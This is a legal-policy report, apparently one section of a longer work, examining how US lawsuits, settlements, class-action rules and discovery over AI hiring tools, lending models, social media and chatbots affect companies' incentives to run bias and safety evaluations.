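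Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 extended the case in two ways, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She let plaintiffs who live outside California sue under the state's discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also said that Workday is directly liable under that law for its own conduct, so the plaintiffs don't have to show that each employer broke it too.

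She also let stand a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by relying on proxies, such as medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools aren't trained to use or even identify race, age or disability. That would be a good answer to a claim of intentional discrimination, but a tool can still produce unequal results by using other information. A tester could check for this by submitting pairs of résumés that differ only in a year of medical leave and comparing the scores, without needing to know which real applicants are disabled.

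No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. More than 15,000 people have joined the age collective. In November 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and to refuse to certify classes for the other claims. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

*Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes Workday's November filings, which show how hard it is for outsiders to test a hiring tool. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyze age, because the data they obtained in discovery doesn't include it. In 2025, Lin expected that graduation years could often stand in for age. If Workday is right, the plaintiffs still have no statistical test of the case's largest claim after more than three years.

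Workday also argues that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless, because most applications fail anyway. The plaintiffs' figures imply about one job offer for every 13 applications made through Workday in 2024. A better test would be whether the gap between older and younger applicants' pass rates is wider at employers that had turned on a challenged feature than at those that hadn't.

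### Has the Workday case led to more testing?

After the June ruling, Workday said it already tests its tools rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The results aren't public, and a magistrate judge has ruled that attorney-client privilege allows Workday to withhold them from the plaintiffs. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Workday began testing because of Mobley, or whether it has changed anything in response to the results.

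In June 2025, a month after the collective order, Workday announced that two outside organizations had accredited its commitment to developing AI responsibly. Workday had probably applied for these credentials earlier, though the timing suggests that the lawsuit made them more useful. An accreditation of a company's commitment doesn't show how its tool treats older applicants.

The case has changed what lawyers tell employers. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) advises them to test regularly for disparate impact, keep good records, and negotiate for access to their vendors' bias tests. If enough customers ask for test results before they buy, even vendors that haven't been sued will have a commercial reason to produce them. The firm also warns that a plaintiff or agency may be able to infer an adverse impact from missing records. This advice is evidence of demand for testing, but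 it doesn't show how many employers follow it.

The threat of discrimination suits is still modest for most vendors. According to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, there has been little litigation over employers' use of AI hiring tools, possibly because applicants often don't know that an employer used one. The legal blog Employment Law Worldview describes lawsuits as rising since 2022, but the number started close to zero.

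### Three agreements and the tests they produced

Tenant screening and lending provide better evidence than hiring, because three companies there have signed agreements that address testing. Only one of these agreements, SafeRent's, came from a private class action, and it may never lead to a test because it requires outside validation only for a new score.

In that case, *Louis v. SafeRent*, the company agreed to pay about $2.3 million, and the court approved the deal in November 2024. SafeRent must also make landlords certify that an applicant has no voucher before it gives them the applicant's score, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024).

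The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) keeps the case under the court's supervision for five years from the date SafeRent confirms the changes. SafeRent admitted nothing, and told Fortune that it still believed its scores were lawful but that litigation was "time-consuming and expensive". For such a company, dropping a feature can be cheaper than proving that it is fair. This may be a good result for voucher holders, because a public agency covers most of their rent and their credit history is therefore a weaker guide to whether the landlord will be paid. But the classes included only people with vouchers, so the settlement did little to establish whether the scores treat Black and Hispanic applicants without vouchers fairly.

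Massachusetts obtained much more testing from Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The state's attorney general investigated how Earnest decided who could borrow and at what price, and announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied breaking the law.

The state objected, among other things, to Earnest's use of the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used it until September 2017 to score applicants who wanted to refinance. Two people with the same income and debts could therefore get different scores because of where they had studied, and the state alleged that this penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. It also alleged that Earnest designed a later model partly to replicate past decisions,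 including arbitrary ones by its staff. A simple comparison of approval rates by race might have revealed either problem, if Earnest had been able to estimate applicants' race.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* lists Earnest's failure to test its models for disparate impact among the practices the state considers unfair in themselves. This goes further than product liability law, where courts seldom accept failure to test as a separate claim. No judge has ruled on the state's theory, because Earnest settled before any lawsuit was filed.

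Earnest agreed to test its lending models and the rules that automatically reject applicants every year. It must also specify which events will trigger extra tests, such as a model update or a credible employee complaint. It has to keep an inventory of its models with the training data, dates of use and test results for each, which would make it much easier to re-create an old model's decisions in a later dispute. Earnest must review its compliance within 180 days, correct any problems it finds, report to the state, and then report annually for three years. The state can ask for the raw data.

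The agreement lets Earnest do all the testing itself and sets no maximum disparity, though it requires the models to comply with antidiscrimination law. The state must keep Earnest's confidential information secret, so borrowers and other lenders may never learn the results. Earnest also had to stop using the cohort default rate and college rankings, regardless of any test results.

The most informative tests came from an agreement reached without a lawsuit. Upstart runs an AI lending platform that considers borrowers' education. Two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, told Upstart that using education could discriminate against communities of color. The three then agreed that a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, would evaluate the platform and make recommendations. The firm published its first report in April 2021 and its fourth and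 last in March 2024.

Relman Colfax followed the steps of a disparate impact claim. It tested whether the model had an adverse impact on any protected group, then looked for alternatives that would perform comparably with less adverse impact. It found no statistical evidence that the model's variables served as close proxies for race or other protected characteristics, but found that Black applicants were approved less often. Relman Colfax (2024) also identified an alternative model that it thought would probably have been viable and would have reduced the disparity.

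Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center (2024), but disagreed about how much accuracy a lender has to give up to use an alternative model. Relman Colfax, the monitor, argued that any comparison should allow for uncertainty about how a model will perform. Suppose the existing model wrongly predicts repayment for 10% of borrowers and the alternative for 10.2%, and that either figure could be off by half a point. The lender could argue that the alternative looks less accurate, and the monitor could respond that the difference is within the margin of error.

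A court could have settled that argument, but the monitor could only make recommendations. A future plaintiff could still use the alternative model from its reports as a starting point for the third step of a claim. That possibility might make other lenders wary of inviting a monitor who publishes. Federal law lets lenders keep some voluntary self-tests confidential, but they lose that advantage when the report is public.

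Upstart's agreement shows that pressure from outside groups can lead a company to do serious testing even if nobody sues. The threat of a suit may have helped, since Upstart knew that both groups understood the law. Earnest likewise settled with a state that could have taken it to court. These cases don't show that lawsuits are unnecessary, but a good test doesn't seem to require filing one, and filing one doesn't seem to guarantee a good test.

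### Claims about notice and consent

Some suits over hiring tools don't require the plaintiffs to prove bias. In January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, which scores candidates for employers. They argue that its scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that covers background checks. If so, applicants have the right to be told about a report, see it and dispute mistakes in it.

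Such a claim is easier to prove than disparate impact, because the plaintiffs need no statistics about other applicants. It also gives Eightfold less reason to test for bias. The company could meet the demands for notice and consent with new forms and a dispute process, without changing its scores. The act does require reporting agencies to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible, which might encourage tests of accuracy. But a score based on accurate facts about each person can still favor one group.

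Notifying applicants that they were scored could indirectly lead to more bias testing. Applicants who know that a company scored them, and can see the score, can more easily compare results and find a lawyer. Mobley and the people who joined his lawsuit had to infer most of this from their rejection emails.

### California makes testing part of the evidence

California's employment rules on automated decisions took effect on October 1, 2025. The state's Civil Rights Council wrote them to explain how existing discrimination law applies to software that makes hiring decisions or helps people make them. The rules make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a discrimination claim and to any defense. They don't require testing, whereas New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

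Under the rules, a court can also consider how recent, broad and effective the testing was, what it found, and what the company did about the results. A plaintiff can argue that a cursory test that never finds anything deserves little weight. A company that found and fixed a disparity can use that in its defense, but if it found one and did nothing, it would probably have been in a better legal position without the test.

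In the résumé example, an employer that hadn't tested would face the ratio of 0.6 and have to explain why it never checked. An employer that had found the same ratio, removed the rule about work gaps and tested again could show that it had raised the ratio to 0.89. It might still be liable to the people it had already rejected. The rules make testing relevant but provide no safe harbor, and courts must decide how much weight to give a good test.

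Lin's June ruling could extend these rules well beyond California. If Workday's work at its headquarters is enough to bring applicants from other states under California law, other vendors based in the state have reason to test with California's rules in mind for all their American customers. They would also have a reason to move their operations elsewhere, although moving would be expensive.

### The federal government steps back

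In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact claims. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which investigates complaints of job discrimination, told its staff to close every investigation based on disparate impact. In 2024, it had filed a brief supporting Mobley's argument that Workday could be liable.

One of the closed investigations concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver. She alleged that Amazon's quotas left drivers no time for bathroom breaks and that this hurt women more than men. Cross sued the EEOC for abandoning her case, but in November 2025 a federal judge in Washington held that she had no standing to challenge the decision. Maatman and colleagues report that the judge suggested she could sue Amazon herself.

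The order didn't repeal Title VII, so the legal standard for a private suit hasn't changed. Maatman and colleagues, who represent employers, still advise companies to audit their hiring for disparate impact. A later administration could also resume enforcement, which matters to a company that expects to use a tool for several years.

But private plaintiffs can't fully replace the EEOC. The agency can demand an employer's records while it investigates, before anyone has filed a suit. Private plaintiffs usually have to draft a complaint and survive a motion to dismiss before they see the data that would show whether they have a case. Lawyers may be willing to take that risk for a large group of applicants, but smaller groups may never bring a claim unless a state investigates. Companies that hire mainly in states that do fewer investigations therefore now have less reason to pay for a bias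 test.

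## How do class actions and coordinated cases change the threat?

Suppose a flawed screening program costs each of 100,000 people $300. None of them will sue alone if a suit costs $50,000. But together they have lost $30 million, and lawyers who expect to keep a quarter of that can afford to spend years on the case and hire a good statistician.

The possibility of a group suit also makes a test worth more to the vendor. Suppose that before release the vendor sees a 20% chance of such a flaw, and that a group suit would succeed half the time. Its expected damages are then $3 million, so a test that reliably finds the flaw is worth up to that much, minus the expected cost of a fix. If people could only sue individually, the same test would save the vendor nothing.

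Plaintiffs in the United States can combine claims in several ways, and the choice depends on the harm. In October 2026, a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action against OpenAI over its collection of children's data. The next day, four people filed separate suits against OpenAI over alleged injuries, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

### What Rule 23 requires

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal courts, and most states have a similar rule. A class must have too many members for all of them to join one suit, and they must share at least one question of law or fact. The named plaintiffs' claims must be typical of the class, and they and their lawyers must be able to represent everyone fairly. If the class wants damages, the judge usually also has to find that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class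 action is better than the alternatives. Members of such a class can opt out, but the result binds everyone who doesn't, including people who never read the notice of the suit.

*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) shows why a common algorithm helps plaintiffs. About 1.5 million women said that Wal-Mart had discriminated against them in pay and promotion. The Supreme Court rejected the class because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion, so no single policy explained why each woman had lost out. A program that scores every applicant by the same method is such a policy, which is roughly how Judge Lin reasoned in the Workday case. This uniformity also makes a bias test more useful, because one test covers everyone the program scores. But vendors often adjust their tools for each customer, and a defendant can argue that applicants scored by different versions don't share a common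 complaint.

Chatbot conversations vary much more than scores do. Two users who died by suicide will have had different illnesses, families and chat histories, and a jury would have to decide separately whether the chatbot caused each death. In *Amchem v. Windsor* (1997), the Supreme Court rejected a class of people exposed to asbestos, partly because they had encountered different products for different lengths of time and some weren't yet ill. A judge can certify a class for a single issue, such as whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o adequately, and leave causation to later trials, but courts disagree about how freely they may do this. Bereaved families also need a class less, because a claim that could be worth millions will attract a lawyer on its own.

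Federal class actions don't cover near misses either. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 class members as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses recover damages. By the same logic, people who used a chatbot with a dangerous flaw that never hurt them would have no claim for damages in federal court, even though the flaw would count as serious in a safety evaluation.

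A class can instead ask only for an injunction, which could include an order that the company test its product. The shared questions then don't have to outweigh the individual ones. But the plaintiffs must show that the company is likely to harm them in the future, which is difficult for someone who has stopped using the product.

### Who controls a group case

The table compares the main forms of group litigation. The collective action in it is the federal kind used for age discrimination.

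| Form | Who is covered | Who controls the case | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class action | Everyone who fits the definition, except those who opt out of a damages class | The named plaintiffs and class lawyers, though a judge must approve any settlement | Damages for the class, an injunction, or both |
| Collective action | Only people who choose to join | The named plaintiffs and their lawyers | Back pay, doubled for willful violations, and orders such as reinstatement |
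| Coordinated proceeding | Only people who file their own suits | Lead lawyers run the shared discovery, but each plaintiff decides whether to settle | Damages for each plaintiff who wins, and sometimes an injunction |
| Attorney general suit | The public of that state, without anyone signing up | The attorney general | Civil penalties, repayment to consumers and an injunction |

Who controls a case matters because a promise to test doesn't pay plaintiffs anything. Class lawyers usually earn a percentage of what they recover, so they have little financial reason to give up $1 million in damages for a better evaluation. An attorney general can make that trade more easily, as Massachusetts did with Earnest, and doesn't need a judge to certify a class. But attorneys general have small budgets compared with the companies they sue, and a newly elected one may drop a predecessor's case.

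### The *K.G.M.* verdict

Lawyers in a coordinated proceeding try a few test cases, known as bellwethers, to learn what juries think the claims are worth. The litigation over social media addiction is the obvious precedent for the coordinated ChatGPT cases. It runs in two proceedings, one in California's state courts and one in federal court.

The plaintiff in *K.G.M. v. Meta* began using social media compulsively as a small child and later suffered from depression and anxiety. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, of which Meta owed 70%, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree, and ten sided with the plaintiff on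 every question about negligence and failure to warn, according to Good Morning America.

The jury never considered strict product liability because the court had rejected those claims. The court regarded the platforms as services and thought negligence better suited to new technology. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* criticizes that decision at length. Jurors instead had to judge how the companies behaved, which can include what they tested. But a finding of negligence doesn't show which failure persuaded the jurors, so other companies can't learn from the verdict which test Meta or YouTube should have run.

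Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) calls the $6 million award minuscule for companies worth trillions of dollars, but thousands of similar suits are pending. If 2,000 plaintiffs each had a 50% chance of winning the same amount, the companies could expect to pay $6 billion. The average case is probably worth less than this assumes, because plaintiffs' lawyers have good reason to try a strong one early. The verdict may also be overturned on appeal. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn it in June, but ABC News reported in July that both companies have appealed.

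Defendants can also limit what others learn from a test case by settling it. In May 2026, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap settled the first federal test case brought by a school district. The companies had picked that case themselves, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Sidesteps School Social Media Lawsuit* quotes the plaintiffs' lawyers as saying that 1,200 districts remained. Those districts still don't know how a jury would have judged the evidence. A claim that fails as a matter of law still fails when cases are coordinated. A California appeals court refused to revive four other districts' negligence and nuisance claims, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

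### What the states obtained from Meta

The states' case against Meta settled soon after it reached trial. Atkins (2026) reported in *Meta To Head To Aug. Advisory Trial In States' Addiction MDL* that the judge planned to decide the claims herself with the help of an eight-member advisory jury. She approved the settlement on August 26, the day the states announced it, according to Mealey's.

JURIST counts a separate Texas settlement of more than $1 billion on top of the main agreement's $17.1 billion. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) divides the total of about $18 billion into $12.7 billion that is guaranteed and $5.3 billion that Meta owes only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits for teenagers and pay matching sums.

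The settlement guarantees all the states together about 6% of the roughly $200 billion that four of them were seeking at trial, according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. Meta had warned that damages could reach $1.4 trillion. A law scholar writing in Fortune (2026) presents this exposure as background to Meta's decision to settle. Such totals are possible because state consumer laws set a penalty for each violation, up to $2,500 in California, and a court may count violations by the number of people affected.

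Most of the settlement terms that affect testing concern whether Meta keeps its promises. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) explain in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that Meta has a year to start distinguishing children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy. Meta can't show that it has reached that level without measuring its errors, so the requirement is in effect a duty to test. If the independent auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise nonbinding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents probably won't see the underlying data.

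Meta also says it will regularly evaluate how often teenagers encounter potentially harmful experiences. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified at the trial, argues that someone independent should measure this. Platformer and Scientific American report plans for a foundation to study teenagers' well-being. According to Platformer, the foundation will get data from users who consent. If its researchers are free to choose their questions, they could produce the settlement's most useful evidence. Neither Meta's nor the California Attorney General's summary of the terms mentions a duty to test new features for harm before release.

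The settlement did more to change the product. For example, Meta must hide like counts from teenagers by default. It had tested this in 2020, and the states presented evidence that it decided against the change after estimating a 1% loss of advertising revenue. For this change, Meta already had a test and lacked only a strong enough reason to act on it.

Testimony at the trial also suggests that the threat of lawsuits can produce safety work that achieves very little. George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on teenagers' well-being at Instagram, found that only 0.165% of teenagers turned on a reminder to take a break. He said his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect Meta against upcoming lawsuits. An AI developer could fund an evaluation team for the same reason. The settlement now requires Meta to turn the reminders on by default.

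The settlement doesn't affect the suits by individuals and school districts, as the privacy group EPIC points out, so Meta still faces those suits after settling with the states. Jennifer King of Stanford told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement puts AI developers on notice that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to protect children. The eight state suits against OpenAI followed seven weeks later.

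### Why *Bartz v. Anthropic* says little about safety

The largest class settlement with an AI developer so far concerned copyright. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on books could be fair use, but that this didn't excuse keeping a library of pirated copies. In July he certified a class of copyright owners, and by September Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works.

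Copyright law allows statutory damages, which a plaintiff can claim without proving any loss. They usually start at $750 per work and rise to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 480,000 works, the total would be between $360 million and $72 billion. When Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the class order, the number of qualifying works was still undecided, and the company put its potential liability in the hundreds of billions. Anthropic settled for a small fraction of the worst case, a sensible price for avoiding a trial that could have ruined it.

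The authors who sued Anthropic could rely on one course of conduct and a list of pirated files, and they did not have to show that piracy had lost any of them a sale. A family suing over a chatbot has none of these advantages, and no comparable law sets a fixed sum for releasing an undertested model. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but did not require any evaluations.

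Where statutory damages do apply to AI tools, they are often for failing to give notice or get consent. If Eightfold's applicant scores are consumer reports, a willful violation of the Fair Credit Reporting Act costs $100 to $1,000 per person, or at least $100 million for a class of a million applicants. A vendor could therefore reasonably spend more on its consent forms than on its bias tests. Legislators could reverse that incentive by setting fixed damages for each person scored by a system that its vendor hadn't tested as the law required.

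### Arbitration clauses and class waivers

Many companies' terms of service require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and give up the right to a class action. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. California law would have let them bring a class action despite the contract, but the Supreme Court held that federal law overrode the California law. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Court enforced a waiver against merchants who could each recover at most $38,549 and would have needed an expert study costing several hundred thousand dollars or more. So a company can often use a contract to block class actions, which again leaves nobody with enough at stake to sue.

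OpenAI's terms for American consumers have included an arbitration clause and a class waiver since 2023. But such terms generally bind only people who accept them, and a tenant rejected because of a SafeRent score never agreed to SafeRent's terms. Minors can usually withdraw from contracts, and the Supreme Court held in 2002 that an employee's arbitration agreement doesn't stop a government agency from suing. The clauses therefore mainly weaken the incentive to test for small harms to a developer's own adult customers, such as bad tax advice.

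Lawyers have responded to class-action waivers by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once. In 2020, a judge ordered DoorDash to arbitrate individually with about 5,000 couriers, as its own contracts required, and the initial fees came to more than $9 million. Mass filings can make a waiver expensive, but arbitration usually involves less discovery than a lawsuit, and it is private, so any test results that emerge are less likely to reach the public or other plaintiffs.

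### Cheap settlements and weak claims

Some class actions end with a payment and little change in the company's conduct. Google agreed to pay $8.5 million over claims that it passed users' search terms to other websites. The lawyers were to receive more than $2 million, six organizations would get most of the rest, and about 129 million class members would get nothing. Google had to explain the practice on its website but could continue it. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether such a settlement was fair. The settlement came to about seven cents per class member, and a company that expects a similar deal has almost no reason to test its products.

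The opposite worry is that a class action can make a weak claim too risky for defendants to fight. Judge Richard Posner made this argument in the *Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* case in 1995, when his court rejected a class of hemophiliacs who had caught HIV from blood products. The manufacturers had won 12 of the first 13 individual trials, but Posner thought a class trial could expose them to $25 billion in damages and bankruptcy.

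If 5,000 people each claimed $5 million and one in 13 won, separate trials would cost the manufacturers about $1.9 billion. A single trial with the same odds has the same expected cost, but it leaves them owing either nothing or $25 billion. Managers who fear bankruptcy might pay well over $1.9 billion to settle before that trial. If careful companies have to settle on much the same terms as careless ones, a good record of testing saves them less money. Defendants have some protection, because they can ask a judge to reject a weak claim before trial and, since 1998, have been able to ask a federal appeals court to review a class certification order immediately.

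### Do stock market listings expose safety statements?

Shareholders can bring class actions over false statements more easily than families can over deaths. Under the main federal rule against securities fraud, investors must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false or misleading statement, and that they lost money when the truth came out. In 1988 the Supreme Court let courts presume that investors rely on a stock's market price, which reflects what the company has said publicly, so lawyers don't have to prove what each investor read.

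Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta already face this risk, and OpenAI filed for a listing shortly before the 42-state subpoena of June 2026. The law is stricter for a company's first public offering. If the registration statement contains a material falsehood, the company is liable to investors who bought those shares, even if the mistake was innocent. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably, so they have reason to ask for the evaluations behind any safety claim. A listing is therefore one of the few occasions when outsiders with money at stake can insist on seeing those evaluations.

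Courts usually dismiss claims over vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously", but investors can check a specific statement such as "we test every model for self-harm risks before release". A warning can also mislead if it describes a problem that has already happened as merely possible. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors pursue such a claim against Alphabet, which had warned of privacy risks in general terms without revealing a known flaw in its Google+ social network. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

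Damages in a shareholder class action can far exceed an injury verdict. If news of a concealed safety failure cut 5% from the value of a $1 trillion developer, and investors who had bought at the inflated price held a tenth of the shares, their losses would be about $5 billion. But the damages depend on how far the stock falls, not on how many people the product hurts, so a biased screening tool that remains profitable might harm thousands of applicants without giving shareholders any claim. A developer can also reduce the risk of such suits by promising less, although it can't leave material risks out of its registration statement.

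Shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee safety. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court allowed such a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The directors allegedly had no system for bringing food safety problems to the board. A board that never sees its company's safety evaluations might face a similar claim.

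Developers may be able to avoid some of this litigation. In September 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission said it would no longer delay a company's listing over bylaws that send investors' claims to arbitration, though Delaware law appears to forbid such bylaws. Federal law also generally bars investors from discovery until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss, so until then they have to find evidence elsewhere, perhaps from a whistleblower or documents that a family's lawyers have already forced the company to produce.

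## When does discovery expose internal evaluations?

Discovery lets plaintiffs demand a company's safety evaluations, but several obstacles can keep a test report from reaching a jury or the public. Suppose the maker of a companion chatbot tests it in March and finds that its safeguard misses 30% of messages from suicidal users. A researcher on the safety team describes the finding in a 20-page report. The company releases the chatbot in May, and a user dies in November. In December a lawyer for the user's family writes to the company, and the family later sues. The rules below apply in federal court, and most state courts have similar ones.

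### Keeping the report, and finding it

A company has to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. In the example, that duty begins in December at the latest, or in November if the company had heard about the death. Before then, it can usually delete old files routinely. If it deleted test reports after six months, it would have deleted this one in September, and the family might never learn that the report existed. A developer that other families had already sued over similar deaths would find it harder to claim that it didn't expect another suit.

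If a company carelessly loses electronic evidence after that point, the judge can take steps to repair the damage to the other side's case, such as letting jurors hear about the loss. But the judge can tell jurors to assume that the evidence was unfavorable only if the company meant to keep it from the other side. Plaintiffs who fear that evidence will be lost can ask the judge in advance to order the company to keep it. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete.

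Plaintiffs also depend on the company to search its records properly. In April 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs asked for the data the car had recorded around the time of the crash, and Tesla said it didn't have it. The plaintiffs' forensic specialist then examined the car's computer and found that it had sent a file to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla located the file on its own servers and said that it had made a mistake and had not hidden evidence.

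In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of them. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator, and has challenged the verdict. The jury didn't explain the punitive award, so nobody can tell how much the missing file contributed to it.

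The file recorded one crash, so it wasn't a safety evaluation. But plaintiffs looking for a lost chatbot evaluation would be in a worse position than the Benavides family, whose expert had the wrecked car to examine, because the only copies may be on the developer's servers.

Judges usually accept a company's word that it doesn't have the material requested. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the job applicants asked for records of the demographic group of each person in the data behind Workday's bias evaluations. Workday replied that "no such data exists". Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this and denied the request in her order of May 19, 2025. A tester can evaluate bias without such records by estimating race and sex from names or using invented résumés, but the order doesn't describe what Workday did.

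### Relevance, proportionality and persistence

The family in the example would ask for every test of how the chatbot responds to users at risk of suicide. Plaintiffs can obtain anything that is relevant to a claim or defense, isn't privileged and is proportional to the needs of the case. The court judges proportionality by considering the amount of money at stake, the importance of the issues, each side's resources and access to the information, and whether the burden of producing the material outweighs its likely benefit. If the company objects, the judge decides whether it must produce the tests.

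A 20-page report costs almost nothing to send, so this rule rarely protects it. The underlying conversations can cost far more to produce. If the test used 50,000 real conversations and a person needed two minutes to remove personal details from each, the work would take about 1,667 hours and cost $100,000 at $60 an hour. A random sample of 2,000 would cost $4,000 and would probably be enough to estimate the failure rate. But size alone doesn't defeat a request. In the copyright litigation, the court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

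Workday argued that its bias-testing data was irrelevant, but Beeler found that the data had "probative value" even if it was "not the best evidence" of disparate impact, as Favro explains in *AI Governance*.

A discovery request can also fail because the plaintiffs' own lawyers don't pursue it. In 2025, Beeler asked both sides for more argument about whether privilege covered Workday's internal data and audit documents, and the plaintiffs never filed theirs. Judge Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the evidence strongly suggested the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" for seven months. Workday had given them a list of its customers in October 2025, but by January they hadn't subpoenaed anyone. They had apparently gone months without downloading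 whole sets of documents. One week before their motion for class certification was due, they asked for six more months.

Lin canceled the deadline, partly because Workday hadn't finished producing documents either. She told the plaintiffs' lawyers to explain themselves and suggested they might bring in others to help. A defendant may therefore keep its tests private for a long time simply because the other side has too few lawyers.

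### Who controls the data?

A company has to produce only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". The chatbot report is on the company's server, so it meets this requirement. Control also covers documents that someone else holds if the company has a legal right to get them on demand.

In April 2026, the plaintiffs in *Mobley* filed a motion to compel Workday to produce its bias tests and its customers' applicant data. They pointed out that Workday's standard contract let it disclose that data if the law required it. Beeler ruled on May 29 that this clause didn't give Workday control of the data, because Workday couldn't demand the data whenever it liked and customers could ask a court to block its release. According to CDF Labor Law, the contract also says that customers own their data, and Workday stores each customer's data separately.

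*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that some of the customers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed by then told them to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, according to Bot Mutiny, so collecting the data employer by employer could take years. This probably helps explain why the plaintiffs' expert still had no data on applicants' ages in November.

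### Subpoenas to outside evaluators

A plaintiff can also subpoena people and organizations outside the lawsuit, including a nonprofit that tested the model. A confidentiality agreement with the developer doesn't excuse the evaluator from complying, although it may require the evaluator to warn the developer, which can then object. If the evaluator objects, the plaintiff has to ask a judge, usually in the evaluator's part of the country, to enforce the subpoena, and the judge must protect the evaluator from significant expense. The judge can also refuse to order the evaluator to reveal trade secrets or the opinions of experts whom neither side hired.

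Courts have ordered researchers to hand over their data in some cases and refused to in others. In 1989, a federal appeals court made a New York medical school give tobacco companies the data behind studies of asbestos workers, with identifying details removed. In 1998, another appeals court refused to give Microsoft the notes of two business professors who had interviewed employees of its rival Netscape. The professors had promised confidentiality, and Microsoft could question the employees itself.

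A family that wants an evaluator's final report should first ask the developer, which almost certainly has a copy. A subpoena to the evaluator is more useful for what the developer doesn't have, such as the evaluator's notes or internal messages in which its staff complained of too little time with the model. It is also the best remedy if the developer has deleted its copy of the report. Evaluators outside the United States are harder to reach, because the family generally needs help from a foreign court.

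Developers can also issue subpoenas. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk. A small nonprofit has to spend time and pay legal fees to comply with a subpoena, even if it has nothing to hide.

### Why Workday could withhold its bias tests

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications about legal advice but not the facts in them, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). The researcher in the example can't refuse to testify about the 30% failure rate just because she told a lawyer about it. Her report isn't privileged either, even if she sent a copy to the legal department, because she wrote it to help managers decide whether to release the chatbot.

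Workday claimed privilege over the data, testing code and results of its bias tests, according to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*. One of Workday's in-house lawyers said in a declaration that lawyers had chosen the data, that the tests were run to obtain legal advice, and that only people who needed the material for that advice could see it.

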